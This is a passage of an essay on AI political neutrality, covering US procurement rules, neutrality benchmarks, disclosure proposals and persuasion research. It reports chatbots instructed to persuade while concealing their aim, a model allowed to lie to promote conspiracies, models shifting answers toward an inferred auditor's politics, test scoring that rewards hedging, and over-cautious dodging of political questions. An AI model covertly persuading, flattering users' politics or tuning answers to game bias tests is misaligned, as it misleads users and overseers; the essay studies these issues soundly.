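The comparison fails in two places, one of which favours the assistant. Nobody can ask the bus reporter to write the same story 10 times under 13 sets of instructions, so readers have to rely largely on what she says about herself, and Gillian Rose showed how little a person may be able to say. Researchers did this with seven models, so an account of an assistant's standpoint can rest on its answers instead of its own description of them.

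The other difference is that the reporter can be held accountable for her story. If she hides the fact that her brother has a taxi, her editor can reprimand her and she could lose her reputation. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that taking a position should have consequences for the person who takes it, because that person has to defend it. A model can defend any answer and loses nothing if the defence fails. Only the people who built and deployed it can be held accountable, and a resident who gets a slanted answer about bus fares may not know whether to complain to the model's maker or to the transport department.

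Neuman suggests that models look impartial partly because no policy affects them, and that this could change when companies give them memory, long-term goals and a role in an organisation. Suppose the transport department has its assistant manage the budget as well as answer residents' questions, and tells it to avoid a deficit. Free buses would make its main task harder, so its answers about fares could start to favour the side that opposes them, even if the assistant doesn't want anything in the way the reporter wants her free ride to work.

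## Whether tests of political neutrality reward AI answers for standing in the middle

Like Paul Taylor, AI developers have critics to fear, but they also have tests that score a model's neutrality, and they can train a model to score higher. This could bring back Rosen's phony mean, depending on what the tests count as neutral. A test that gives full marks to any answer that presents two sides will favour a model that never identifies which side is right.

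### Accusations and contracts

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that politicians of both parties had been asking for proof that models aren't biased. Within a week, the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) disputed OpenAI's figure that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of bias. It pointed out that the company had signed far more training deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones. That complaint concerns the training data rather than the answers, but a developer could reasonably conclude that critics would keep looking for bias.

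By then the US government had become a more powerful critic. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

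One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. People of any politics can object to those pictures because they were inaccurate. The order is less convincing when it treats the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the same problem. Americans disagree about how much systemic racism explains, and the order takes a side while demanding neutrality. It also names DEI, and no other ideology, as a dogma.

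Still, the order doesn't require models to take middle positions. It allows a developer to build in an ideological judgment if users can readily see it, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. This is fairly close to Rosen's remedy.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's guidance to agencies, turned the principles into contract terms. Vendors must supply some basic documents and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), it reads more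 like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts and uses "woke" only when citing the order's title.

Some of the contract language goes further than the order. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) prohibits responses that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The department can withhold payment from a contractor who doesn't fix a breach, and can end the contract.

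"Viewpoint" is a broad term. If opponents of free buses say the plan will cost $100 million, an assistant that reports the auditor's figure of $30 million puts their viewpoint at a disadvantage. The same clause requires accuracy, which should protect the assistant, but it doesn't rank the two duties. A nervous contractor might decide that the safest answer gives both sides' figures without saying which is right.

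The order was still in force in autumn 2026, and agencies were still writing it into their contracts. In June the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a revised draft clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft keeps the two principles but drops an earlier mention of DEI. Jenner & Block, another law firm, noted that the draft also drops wording that had asked contractors only for "commercial efforts" to comply, which makes this part stricter. In a 20 October memo, the Pentagon gave purchasing staff template language and said compliance was mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

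None of this specifies which test a vendor should use or what score would be good enough. The political economist Andrew Hall complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hadn't said how to define or measure ideological bias. Vendors therefore have an incentive to choose tests that their models pass.

It is harder to show that the pressure has changed the models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Under the new prompt, Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that its holders would accept the description. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* described the company's neutrality training as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States. That may be part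 of the explanation, but Rosen, who was not seeking a federal contract, proposed almost the same test of intellectual honesty in 2010. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington.

### How a score can favour the wrong model

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Seventy depend on values, such as whether free travel for night cleaners is worth a higher tax bill. The other 30 ask for a fact, such as the auditor's estimate of the plan's cost. The test counts how many answers give both sides.

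Three hypothetical models take the test. The first gives both sides on every question of value and reports the finding on every question of fact. The second gives both sides on every question. The third argues for a single party's position on 30 of the 70 questions of value and gives both sides on every other question.

| Model | Score if two-sided answers count | Score if questions of fact need the finding |
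|---|---|---|
| Both sides on values, findings on facts | 70% | 100% |
| Both sides on everything | 100% | 70% |
| One party's side on 30 questions of value, both sides on the rest | 70% | 40% |

Under the first scoring method, the best model ties with the worst. The best model's developer can raise its score only by training it to bury its 30 findings under rebuttals, which would make it less useful.

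The other way of scoring removes that incentive, but someone first has to decide which questions belong in Hallin's sphere of legitimate debate. A tester can get this wrong in either direction, rewarding hedging by treating the cost of the buses as a matter of opinion, or rewarding taking sides by treating the worth of the plan as a matter of fact. Many real questions also mix fact and opinion. A good answer to "Should the city make its buses free?" gives one figure for the cost and at least two views of whether to pay it, so a grader has to assess each part separately.

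### Counting two-sided answers

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for xAI's Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included both kinds of argument in 93 percent of its answers.

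This test has the flaw shown in the example. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, so the *Post* counted its answer as the balanced one. The question isn't factual, so a model that declines to argue for conquest isn't stating a fact, but few Americans of either party would think worse of it. The Decoder also points out that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

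A critic who repeated the experiment found that the results depended heavily on the instructions. The *Post* had told the models to answer in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade level, which leaves room for about one long sentence. With those instructions, the critic also got roughly 80 percent left-only answers from GPT-5.5. The share fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the instructions. The critic then dropped questions like the one about conquest, keeping only those where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans the right-leaning one. This lowered the share to 15.8 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38 percent to none.

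The *Post*'s headline figure is therefore little evidence of how a model behaves in a typical conversation. It is still somewhat informative, because some people do ask for short answers, and if a model usually gives the left's argument when it has room for only one, it leans left.

The critic's scores for the remaining questions are more damaging to the method. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers, so a count of two-sided answers would make it look fairly balanced. But 72.6 percent of its answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning position, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. The method can therefore penalise short answers for leaving something out and pass long ones that set out both cases but side with the same party every time.

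The graders in this rescoring were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They mostly agreed with each other, and the critic checked samples by hand. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, by Harding's reasoning, comparing their scores can't reveal an assumption they share.

### Asking people which answers lean

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to grade the answers, which were shown in pairs without naming the models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

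*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people on average couldn't distinguish from neutral. Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased output, had the second-highest perceived slant. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date. The agreement between the parties is more interesting because it makes the result hard to dismiss as conservatives complaining.

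One question was whether to keep the death penalty. One answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence, and people were surely right to judge it left-leaning.

The researchers then told the models to be neutral. People found the new answers less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use the models that wrote them. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". On the death penalty, a Google model set out strong arguments for each side and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

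That is a good answer to a question about values. But if people trust answers that call an issue complex, a company that trains its model on their ratings will get more such answers, including on issues that aren't complex. The study doesn't show this happening, since most of its topics involve trade-offs that facts can't settle. On the 30 questions of fact in the example, people might well rate a plain finding as slanted if it helped one party. Hall says that what users think is neutral may be factually wrong. He plans to test questions with clear facts, and suspects that stating the facts may come across as bias. The experiment in which readers distrusted journalists who corrected a false claim gives some reason to think he is right.

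A score based on perception also depends on the raters. American and British raters place the centre of an argument about public health care in different places, so the same answer can seem neutral to one group and slanted to the other. Hall raises a related worry that a neutral manner may favour the status quo. For example, an answer that concludes that reasonable people disagree gives readers little reason to change the law.

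### Comparing answers to opposite requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in a pair ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. For example, one might ask about health care policy from a Democratic point of view and the other from a Republican one. A Claude model grades whether the two answers have similar depth and quality, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. This grade doesn't depend on how many sides an answer contains. The test separately measures whether the answers acknowledge other views and whether the model refuses.

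Fortune reported that in November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. More recent scores are close to 100 percent. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9 percent when developers use it with no added instructions, and 99.0 percent on the company's own site, where it has a system prompt.

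If a supporter and an opponent of free buses each ask what the plan would cost, an assistant that gives both the auditor's $30 million figure with equal care earns full marks without presenting a second side to either. Published figures suggest that models can score well this way in practice. With no added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 scored 11.7 points higher for even-handedness than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but acknowledged other views slightly less often (41.4 percent of the time, down from 45.7). If the test rewarded models for adding a second side, both scores would probably have risen. But anyone who treated a higher acknowledgement score as better would again be counting two-sided answers.

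An assistant could also try to treat both sides equally by giving each equally little information. Whether this scores well depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. The Claude grader marked such pairs down. Another developer could run the same prompts with a more lenient grader and get a high score for evasive answers.

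A high score doesn't rule out evasion elsewhere, either. In a separate set of about 4,100 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 dodged sensitive political and social questions, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of the company's other recent models.

The pairs cause a different problem when the evidence favours one side. Suppose one user asks for an article arguing that free buses will cost $100 million, and another asks for one arguing for $20 million. An honest assistant would have to object more strongly to the first request, because that figure is much further from the auditor's. A grader looking for equal depth and quality might mark the pair down, and the developer could recover the points by training the model to argue both figures equally well. This would repeat the problem of the phony mean, but across two answers instead of within one. How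 much this matters depends on how many of the 150 topics have a factual answer that helps one party. On most questions of value, a fair-minded person would want equal treatment.

Anthropic also designed the test, chose the grader and sells one of the models tested. It admitted that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). But it published the test for others to run, and two competitors' models scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first results, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't only seeking a flattering number.

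### A neutral tone in human-rights reporting

All these tests check whether answers favour one side. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) argue in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* that an answer can also do harm through a tone that favours nobody. They asked GPT-4o to edit 11 news articles by human writers, mostly on politics and social issues, and to write a new article on the same topic as each. Six people rated all the versions, without knowing which were which, on seven-point scales for racial bias, gender bias, political lean, tone and how factual the article seemed.

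The model tended to pull articles toward the middle of the scales. It made articles that were hostile to a minority less hostile, which is an improvement. It also made favourable articles less favourable, which may not be an improvement, because an article could earn a high rating on the racial bias scale by quoting the people it was about. An article on immigration that ignored the minorities involved would get a zero, the neutral score, so a developer who aimed for zero could reach it by cutting the immigrants' quotations.

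Suppose a reporter's story quotes three villagers who saw soldiers burn their homes, and an AI editor changes this to say that residents and the army disagree about how the fires began. The new version may be fair if nobody has checked what happened, but if satellite pictures show the soldiers burning the homes, it is "he said, she said" reporting that also leaves out the best witnesses.

The measurements only weakly support this worry. For articles that had been favourable to a racial minority, the typical rating fell by 0.4 points when GPT-4o wrote its own version and by 0.1 when it edited the original. With so few articles, chance could easily produce either change. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi also warn that a polite, measured tone makes misinformation more convincing. Editing did raise the perceived factuality of articles that had seemed unconvincing, by a typical 1.25 points, but that could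 also be chance, and articles the model wrote from scratch seemed less factual than the originals. The experiment didn't test the further harms they describe, such as readers becoming less inclined to help victims; the evidence for those comes from other research. They chose the 11 articles by hand, recruited the raters by convenience, and tested only one model, which is now old.

Their other result matters for any test that uses a model as the grader. They ran the same articles through an automated bias rater built on a language model, and its ratings of political lean matched the human ones only about a fifth of the time. It gave the same rating to an article that called sexism and racism fictional as to one that explained why they are wrong. It also labelled almost every neutral article left-leaning. Comparing two answers, as Anthropic's grader does, is probably easier than rating a single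 article, and newer models may do better at both. But if a developer trained an assistant to score well with a rater like that one, the assistant's score would rise as its answers moved to the right of what human readers consider neutral.

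## What an assistant could honestly say about its own standpoint

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI model can be politically neutral, and that nobody could verify it if one were. Like Rosen, they regard the centre as a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. They also argue that the ideal of neutrality puts some values, such as tolerance and civility, ahead of others, and that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. To verify neutrality, an observer would have to predict everything a model's answers lead to, or read its makers' minds to learn their intentions.

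The point about silence seems the weakest of these. If an assistant won't discuss free buses, the city keeps its $2 fare, but a dentist who doesn't discuss politics with patients hasn't endorsed the fare either. The other points are enough for the conclusion, which is modest. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it:

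- In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question by offering related information, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased.
- Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, reflect each user's own politics, or come with an account of its known biases.
- Across the whole market, systems with different leanings can coexist, as they have begun to do now that some companies sell chatbots with a declared ideology.

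Each of these approaches has a drawback. A refusal can stop people from learning what their rights are. If a model is asked how much a state should spend on schools and reports only that they now get 30 percent of the budget, it may seem to endorse 30 percent. Reflecting each user's politics is hard to distinguish from flattery, since the taxi driver and the night cleaner would each hear that they were right about the buses.

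Fisher and colleagues also checked which methods models were already using. They wanted plain answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave plain answers to 64.6 percent of them, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 68.8 percent by setting out several views. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the responses with only a small human check. The result still shows how a method that suits questions of value, such as whether to make buses free, can also be applied to whether people have rights.

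### One question and three tests

The Declaration forbids torture, so an assistant following this scheme would answer "Should governments torture people?" plainly. "Is waterboarding torture?" is harder to classify. The United Nations Convention against Torture covers severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that officials intentionally inflict for purposes such as getting information. American criminal law is narrower and counts mental suffering only if the harm is prolonged. Government lawyers relied on this in 2002 when they advised that waterboarding wasn't torture. So the question involves facts about what waterboarding does, a choice between definitions, and a political dispute.

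An assistant could reply that it has no view and that people disagree. Three tests help to compare this reply with the alternatives:

- **Truth:** Is what the assistant tells the user about itself true?
- **Visibility:** Can the user see the choices that shaped the answer?
- **Loudness:** Would the answer change if one side merely grew louder, with no new evidence?

"I have no view" might be true, if a model can't have views. But it hides the fact that somebody decided to present two sides of this question and not of the question about governments. It also lets loud objections determine which questions are treated as disputed. The *New York Times* made this mistake when it dropped the word "torture" after officials objected, since there was no second side to report until they did.

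### Withholding a verdict openly

An openly reticent assistant might answer: "Americans have disputed whether waterboarding is torture. My developer has told me not to give verdicts on questions like this, but I can explain the definitions and the arguments."

This statement is true if the developer has given that instruction, and unlike "I don't share my opinions", it doesn't imply that the assistant has a settled opinion. The user learns that there is a rule and who made it, and can look elsewhere for a verdict. The strongest reason for reticence is the assistant's reach. A columnist who is wrong about free buses misleads the column's readers and can be answered by other columnists, whereas a popular assistant may give the same wrong verdict in millions of private conversations, with no one else there to reply.

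The main weakness of this approach is that loud disagreement can stop the assistant from giving a verdict. A developer has to decide which questions are too disputed, and a rule based on how much people are arguing has the same problem as Sulzberger's rule for newspapers. The developer could instead withhold verdicts only on questions that depend on values. The assistant could then still say what the buses cost, but waterboarding would remain difficult, because deciding whether it is torture requires someone to judge how much suffering is "severe".

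An assistant that declines to give a verdict still makes many choices that users don't see, such as which definition to explain first and whether to mention what the prisoner feels.

### Publishing the choices

Another option is to let the answer reflect a standpoint and tell users what shaped that standpoint. Ludovico Giacomo Conti and Peter Seele proposed in 2025 that AI systems should come with an "AI Positionality Statement". As Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the proposal, programmers would first set out their own assumptions and political biases. The statement would then describe for users the "residual and inherited biases" that may skew the system's output.

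Fisher and colleagues similarly suggest a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would describe a system's leanings on economic and social questions separately, and perhaps its attitude to the establishment. It would also list likely sources of those leanings, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that rated and tested the model. They want separate labels for different countries and languages because a system's biases often differ between them.

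An assistant asked whether waterboarding is torture could say yes and link to a page with three facts: the developer's guidelines put international legal definitions ahead of national ones, most of the people who rated the model's answers were American, and the model called waterboarding torture in 94 of 100 test conversations. A user who thinks American law should decide the matter could then see that their objection is to the guidelines' ranking of legal definitions. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model that seems to speak from everywhere as "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". A page like this would show users some of what shaped the model's answer.

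This option does best on visibility, but whether a statement is true depends on what goes into it. A programmer who lists her politics will leave things out, for the same reasons Gillian Rose couldn't give a full account of herself. Guidelines describe what a developer wanted, and Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research showing that models commonly fail to follow theirs. The figure of 94 in 100 is the most useful item on the page because it describes what the model did.

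Disclosure also doesn't improve a bad rule. If a developer published a guideline telling its model to say "enhanced interrogation" whenever the government objected to the word "torture", the disclosure would be true and visible, but the answer would still change when officials complained. Disclosure doesn't cancel the effect of a slanted answer either. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. And experiments with news readers suggest that many people would never open a disclosure page.

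### Asking each side whether the answer is fair

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from the people who disagree rather than from the model. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, first considers training an assistant never to change anyone's political views. He rejects this because people should sometimes change their minds. An assistant trained that way would have a reason to hide good evidence, or even lie, to keep users' views the same.

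Stray proposes "maximum equal approval." Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others, not whether they agree with it or would have written it themselves. The best answer is the one that the same share of each side approves, with that share as high as possible. Stray took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

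Imagine that a developer has three drafts of an answer about free buses, and that 80 percent of residents support the plan.

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | All residents who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

C wins under Stray's rule. B is equally fair to both sides, but fewer people on either side approve of it than of C. A would win a simple vote, because supporters outnumber opponents four to one and their approval outweighs the opponents' complaints. Stray's rule ignores the size of a side once researchers have decided to count it. This protects minorities and seems right for an assistant that serves everyone.

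The rule needs a small change. Under it, a fourth draft with 75 percent approval from supporters and 65 percent from opponents would lose to C because the two figures aren't equal, even though both sides would like it better. Elsewhere in the same essay, Stray describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. By that standard the fourth draft wins, because even its less satisfied side reaches 65 percent. This standard seems better, since nobody gains when a developer makes an answer worse for one side to make the numbers equal.

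Stray's rule works well for disputes like the one over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Stray cites research in which models gave different answers about which country it belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Under his rule, speakers of both languages would get the same account, and each should be able to find their side's case in it. He warns that on the most bitter questions, only 20 percent of each side might approve of the best available draft, because partisans tend to see even careful reports as hostile.

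On waterboarding, the winning draft would probably explain that people who call it torture point to the deliberate terror of drowning and to the convention, while those who disagree argue that it causes neither severe physical pain nor lasting mental harm. If people on both sides had been surveyed and had judged this wording fair, the assistant could honestly say that it used the wording for that reason. Stray thinks a developer could eventually train a model to predict the survey results. If the wording were chosen that way, the assistant should say that it is relying on a prediction.

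### What the rule does with a settled fact

Stray uses the shape of the earth as an example. He thinks hedging such a well-supported fact every time would be tiresome, and he wants an assistant to give the consensus answer where there is no real debate. But if the user believes the earth is flat, he would have the assistant include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the case for a round earth will be more convincing. If an important policy depended on the question, he would consider showing everyone the flat-earth arguments.

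This is more defensible than it may sound, because hearing an argument isn't the same as treating it as correct. A teacher can explain why people once thought the sun went round the earth without leaving the class in doubt. The difficulty is that choosing answers by survey approval could favor one that leaves out the best evidence. In the free-bus example, where the auditor estimates a cost of $30 million, one draft might explain the opponents' figure of $100 million and then report that the auditor found it far too high. Another might give both sides' figures and leave out the auditor. Perhaps 80 percent of supporters and 40 percent of opponents would approve of the first draft, compared with 55 percent of each side for the second. Either version of Stray's rule would then choose the second draft.

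Stray expects people who care about accuracy to mark down an answer that omits important evidence. In this example, supporters' approval does fall, by 25 points, but opponents' approval rises by 15, which decides the result because theirs was the lower figure. The outcome would be different if opponents answered the question Stray actually asks, which is whether the answer represents their view fairly. The draft that includes the auditor does, and more of them ought to say so. The rule therefore depends on people admitting that an answer is fair to them even when it shows they are wrong, and some people will refuse.

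That refusal can give a side more influence, even though recruiting more members can't. The side gains by becoming harder to satisfy, much as the opponents of free buses could move the midpoint by exaggerating. People can also get a view counted as a side by making it seem widespread. Stray admits this weakness and mentions that someone might exploit it by planting false material in a model's training data. He thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups for each question, so somebody has to choose them, and users won't see that choice unless the developer publishes it.

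Most of these problems shrink if every draft includes the established findings and the rule applies only to how an assistant presents a disagreement about values. The developer would then survey people about drafts that all contain the $30 million. This departs from Stray's proposal, because someone other than the two sides has to decide what is established.

### Giving a conclusion and its reasons

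An assistant can also answer the question. For example:

"Yes, waterboarding is torture under the UN convention. It makes people feel that they are drowning, and interrogators used it deliberately to get information. I am judging that this terror counts as severe suffering, and most people would probably agree. American law requires mental harm to be prolonged, so the legal argument is closer there. Neither definition settles the moral question of whether such treatment could ever be justified."

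Users can check nearly everything in this answer. Its only statement about the assistant is which standard the assistant is applying, so it makes no doubtful claims about whether a model has opinions. It also passes the test of loudness more convincingly than the other three answers. The reasoning would not change if officials objected to the word tomorrow, and the answer would be the same if another country's interrogators were involved. The *Times* could have defended its position more easily in 2010 if it had been able to say both things.

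The assistant's conclusion may be wrong, or its developer may have let politics determine which questions get a conclusion. Giving reasons offers some protection, since users can look for gaps in them, but an articulate model can supply plausible reasons for almost anything. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory and had allowed to lie. The model shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote the theories, and later corrections reversed the damage.

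So reasons shouldn't reassure anyone unless something also keeps them accurate. An instruction to be accurate helps prevent invented evidence, but it may help less with an answer that is true but selective, such as one about the buses that mentions only the costs.

This option's other weakness is that readers still can't see every judgment behind an answer. The sample answer marks "severe" as a judgment but not the decision to put the UN convention before American law. If it also explained that decision and the decision to mention drowning, few people would read to the end. A published guideline could cover such recurring choices more efficiently, so this option works better with some of the disclosure that Conti and Seele want.

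### Whether a model can describe its own leanings

Recent research gives little reason to trust an assistant's description of its own standpoint, such as "I tend to lean slightly left on social questions," though giving one when asked would be an easier way to disclose that standpoint.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measured how far models agreed with statements about their own preferences, then compared this with what they recommended in scenarios built from the same statements. The self-reports predicted the recommendations poorly and often failed to show which models had more of a given trait. Some mismatches are reasonable. A model might agree that it usually favours seeing the other person's side, then advise against it where the other person's opinion is plainly harmful. People make similar exceptions, and their descriptions of themselves can still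 be accurate.

People's stated values aren't a reliable guide to their choices either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave humans and models a standard questionnaire about their values and a set of concrete choices, and found only a weak match between answers and choices in both groups. So a reporter's statement of outlook has the same weakness.

Many models give neutral answers about their preferences when allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer that two options were equal or that it depends. Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. Forcing a choice would have produced an apparent preference on every question, even where a model may have had none. For a user, "it depends" could mean that the model has no preference or that it learned to answer that way.

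A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on standard political tests by default, and moved right when the person asking was introduced as a conservative Republican. Moves to the right outweighed moves to the left by a factor of eight. The models that initially leaned furthest left moved most, which the paper takes as a sign that they were adapting to an audience rather than expressing a fixed disposition. Six models are thin evidence, and a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. But *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found the same kind of adaptation in more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Users' stated ideology had a much larger effect than their race, gender, age or education.

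None of these experiments tested the sentence "I lean slightly left". If models adapt that sentence too, a conservative and a progressive could ask the same assistant about its politics and get different answers, each designed to please. A fixed statement from the developer avoids this, but the leaning it describes varies with how it is measured. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models look progressive on abstract statements and closer to the centre on concrete policies. It also cites research in which translating a German voting quiz into English shifted a model's measured position by 3.5 points.

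An honest disclosure would therefore report measurements and the conditions under which they were made. For example, a developer could publish how far its model favoured left-leaning positions on abstract questions when tested in English with no information about the user, and how far its answers moved toward the user's politics once the user mentioned them. The assistant could give those figures and their source when asked. This is less engaging than a confession, but others can check it by repeating the test.

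### How much an answer changes people's minds

Developers may prefer reticence because assistants can be persuasive when they argue for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open argument with hidden slant. The study assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The hidden slant moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the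 open conversation by 21.

The experiment doesn't show that openness caused the larger effect in the third group, although the figures make an assistant that argues for its conclusions look far more dangerous than one that merely leans, and so seem to favour reticence. People in that group had a whole conversation about the policy, while those with the slanted chatbot met its arguments only when they happened to raise the subject. The researchers also point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. And an assistant that answers a question about waterboarding in five sentences, including the best point against its conclusion, isn't making a sustained effort to persuade.

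Another experiment kept the chatbot the same and varied only what people knew about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without any label, it moved them 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. The shift was 6.3 points among participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

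"I am an AI" is therefore almost useless as a disclosure, while "I have been told to persuade you of this" halves the persuasive effect. That half the effect remains supports the warning by Fisher and colleagues that people can know about a bias and still be influenced by it. Participants who saw the instructions also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, so organisations with something to hide have a reason not to reveal those instructions voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

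A warning may not always have this effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning also made people harder to persuade, in two studies with 3,208 participants. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The estimate was imprecise enough that the warning could have reduced the effect by about 6 points, so the results may not conflict. A warning may also matter less when the evidence is strong. In the same research, the AI lost most of its effect only when it had to argue without facts or reasoned counterarguments.

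If that explanation is right, it favours giving conclusions with reasons on questions of fact, because users who know what the assistant is doing would discount its rhetoric and still respond to its evidence. Evidence may not be able to settle questions of value, and an assistant that argued for free buses would be moving people toward the priorities of its developer or raters.

One finding suggests that users might not push back enough. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that some of them believed was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Other research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that people were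 about equally persuaded whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Still, an assistant that states a conclusion could add what would change it, such as a new audit of the bus plan, so that users have a reason to object.

### Influence without a stated opinion

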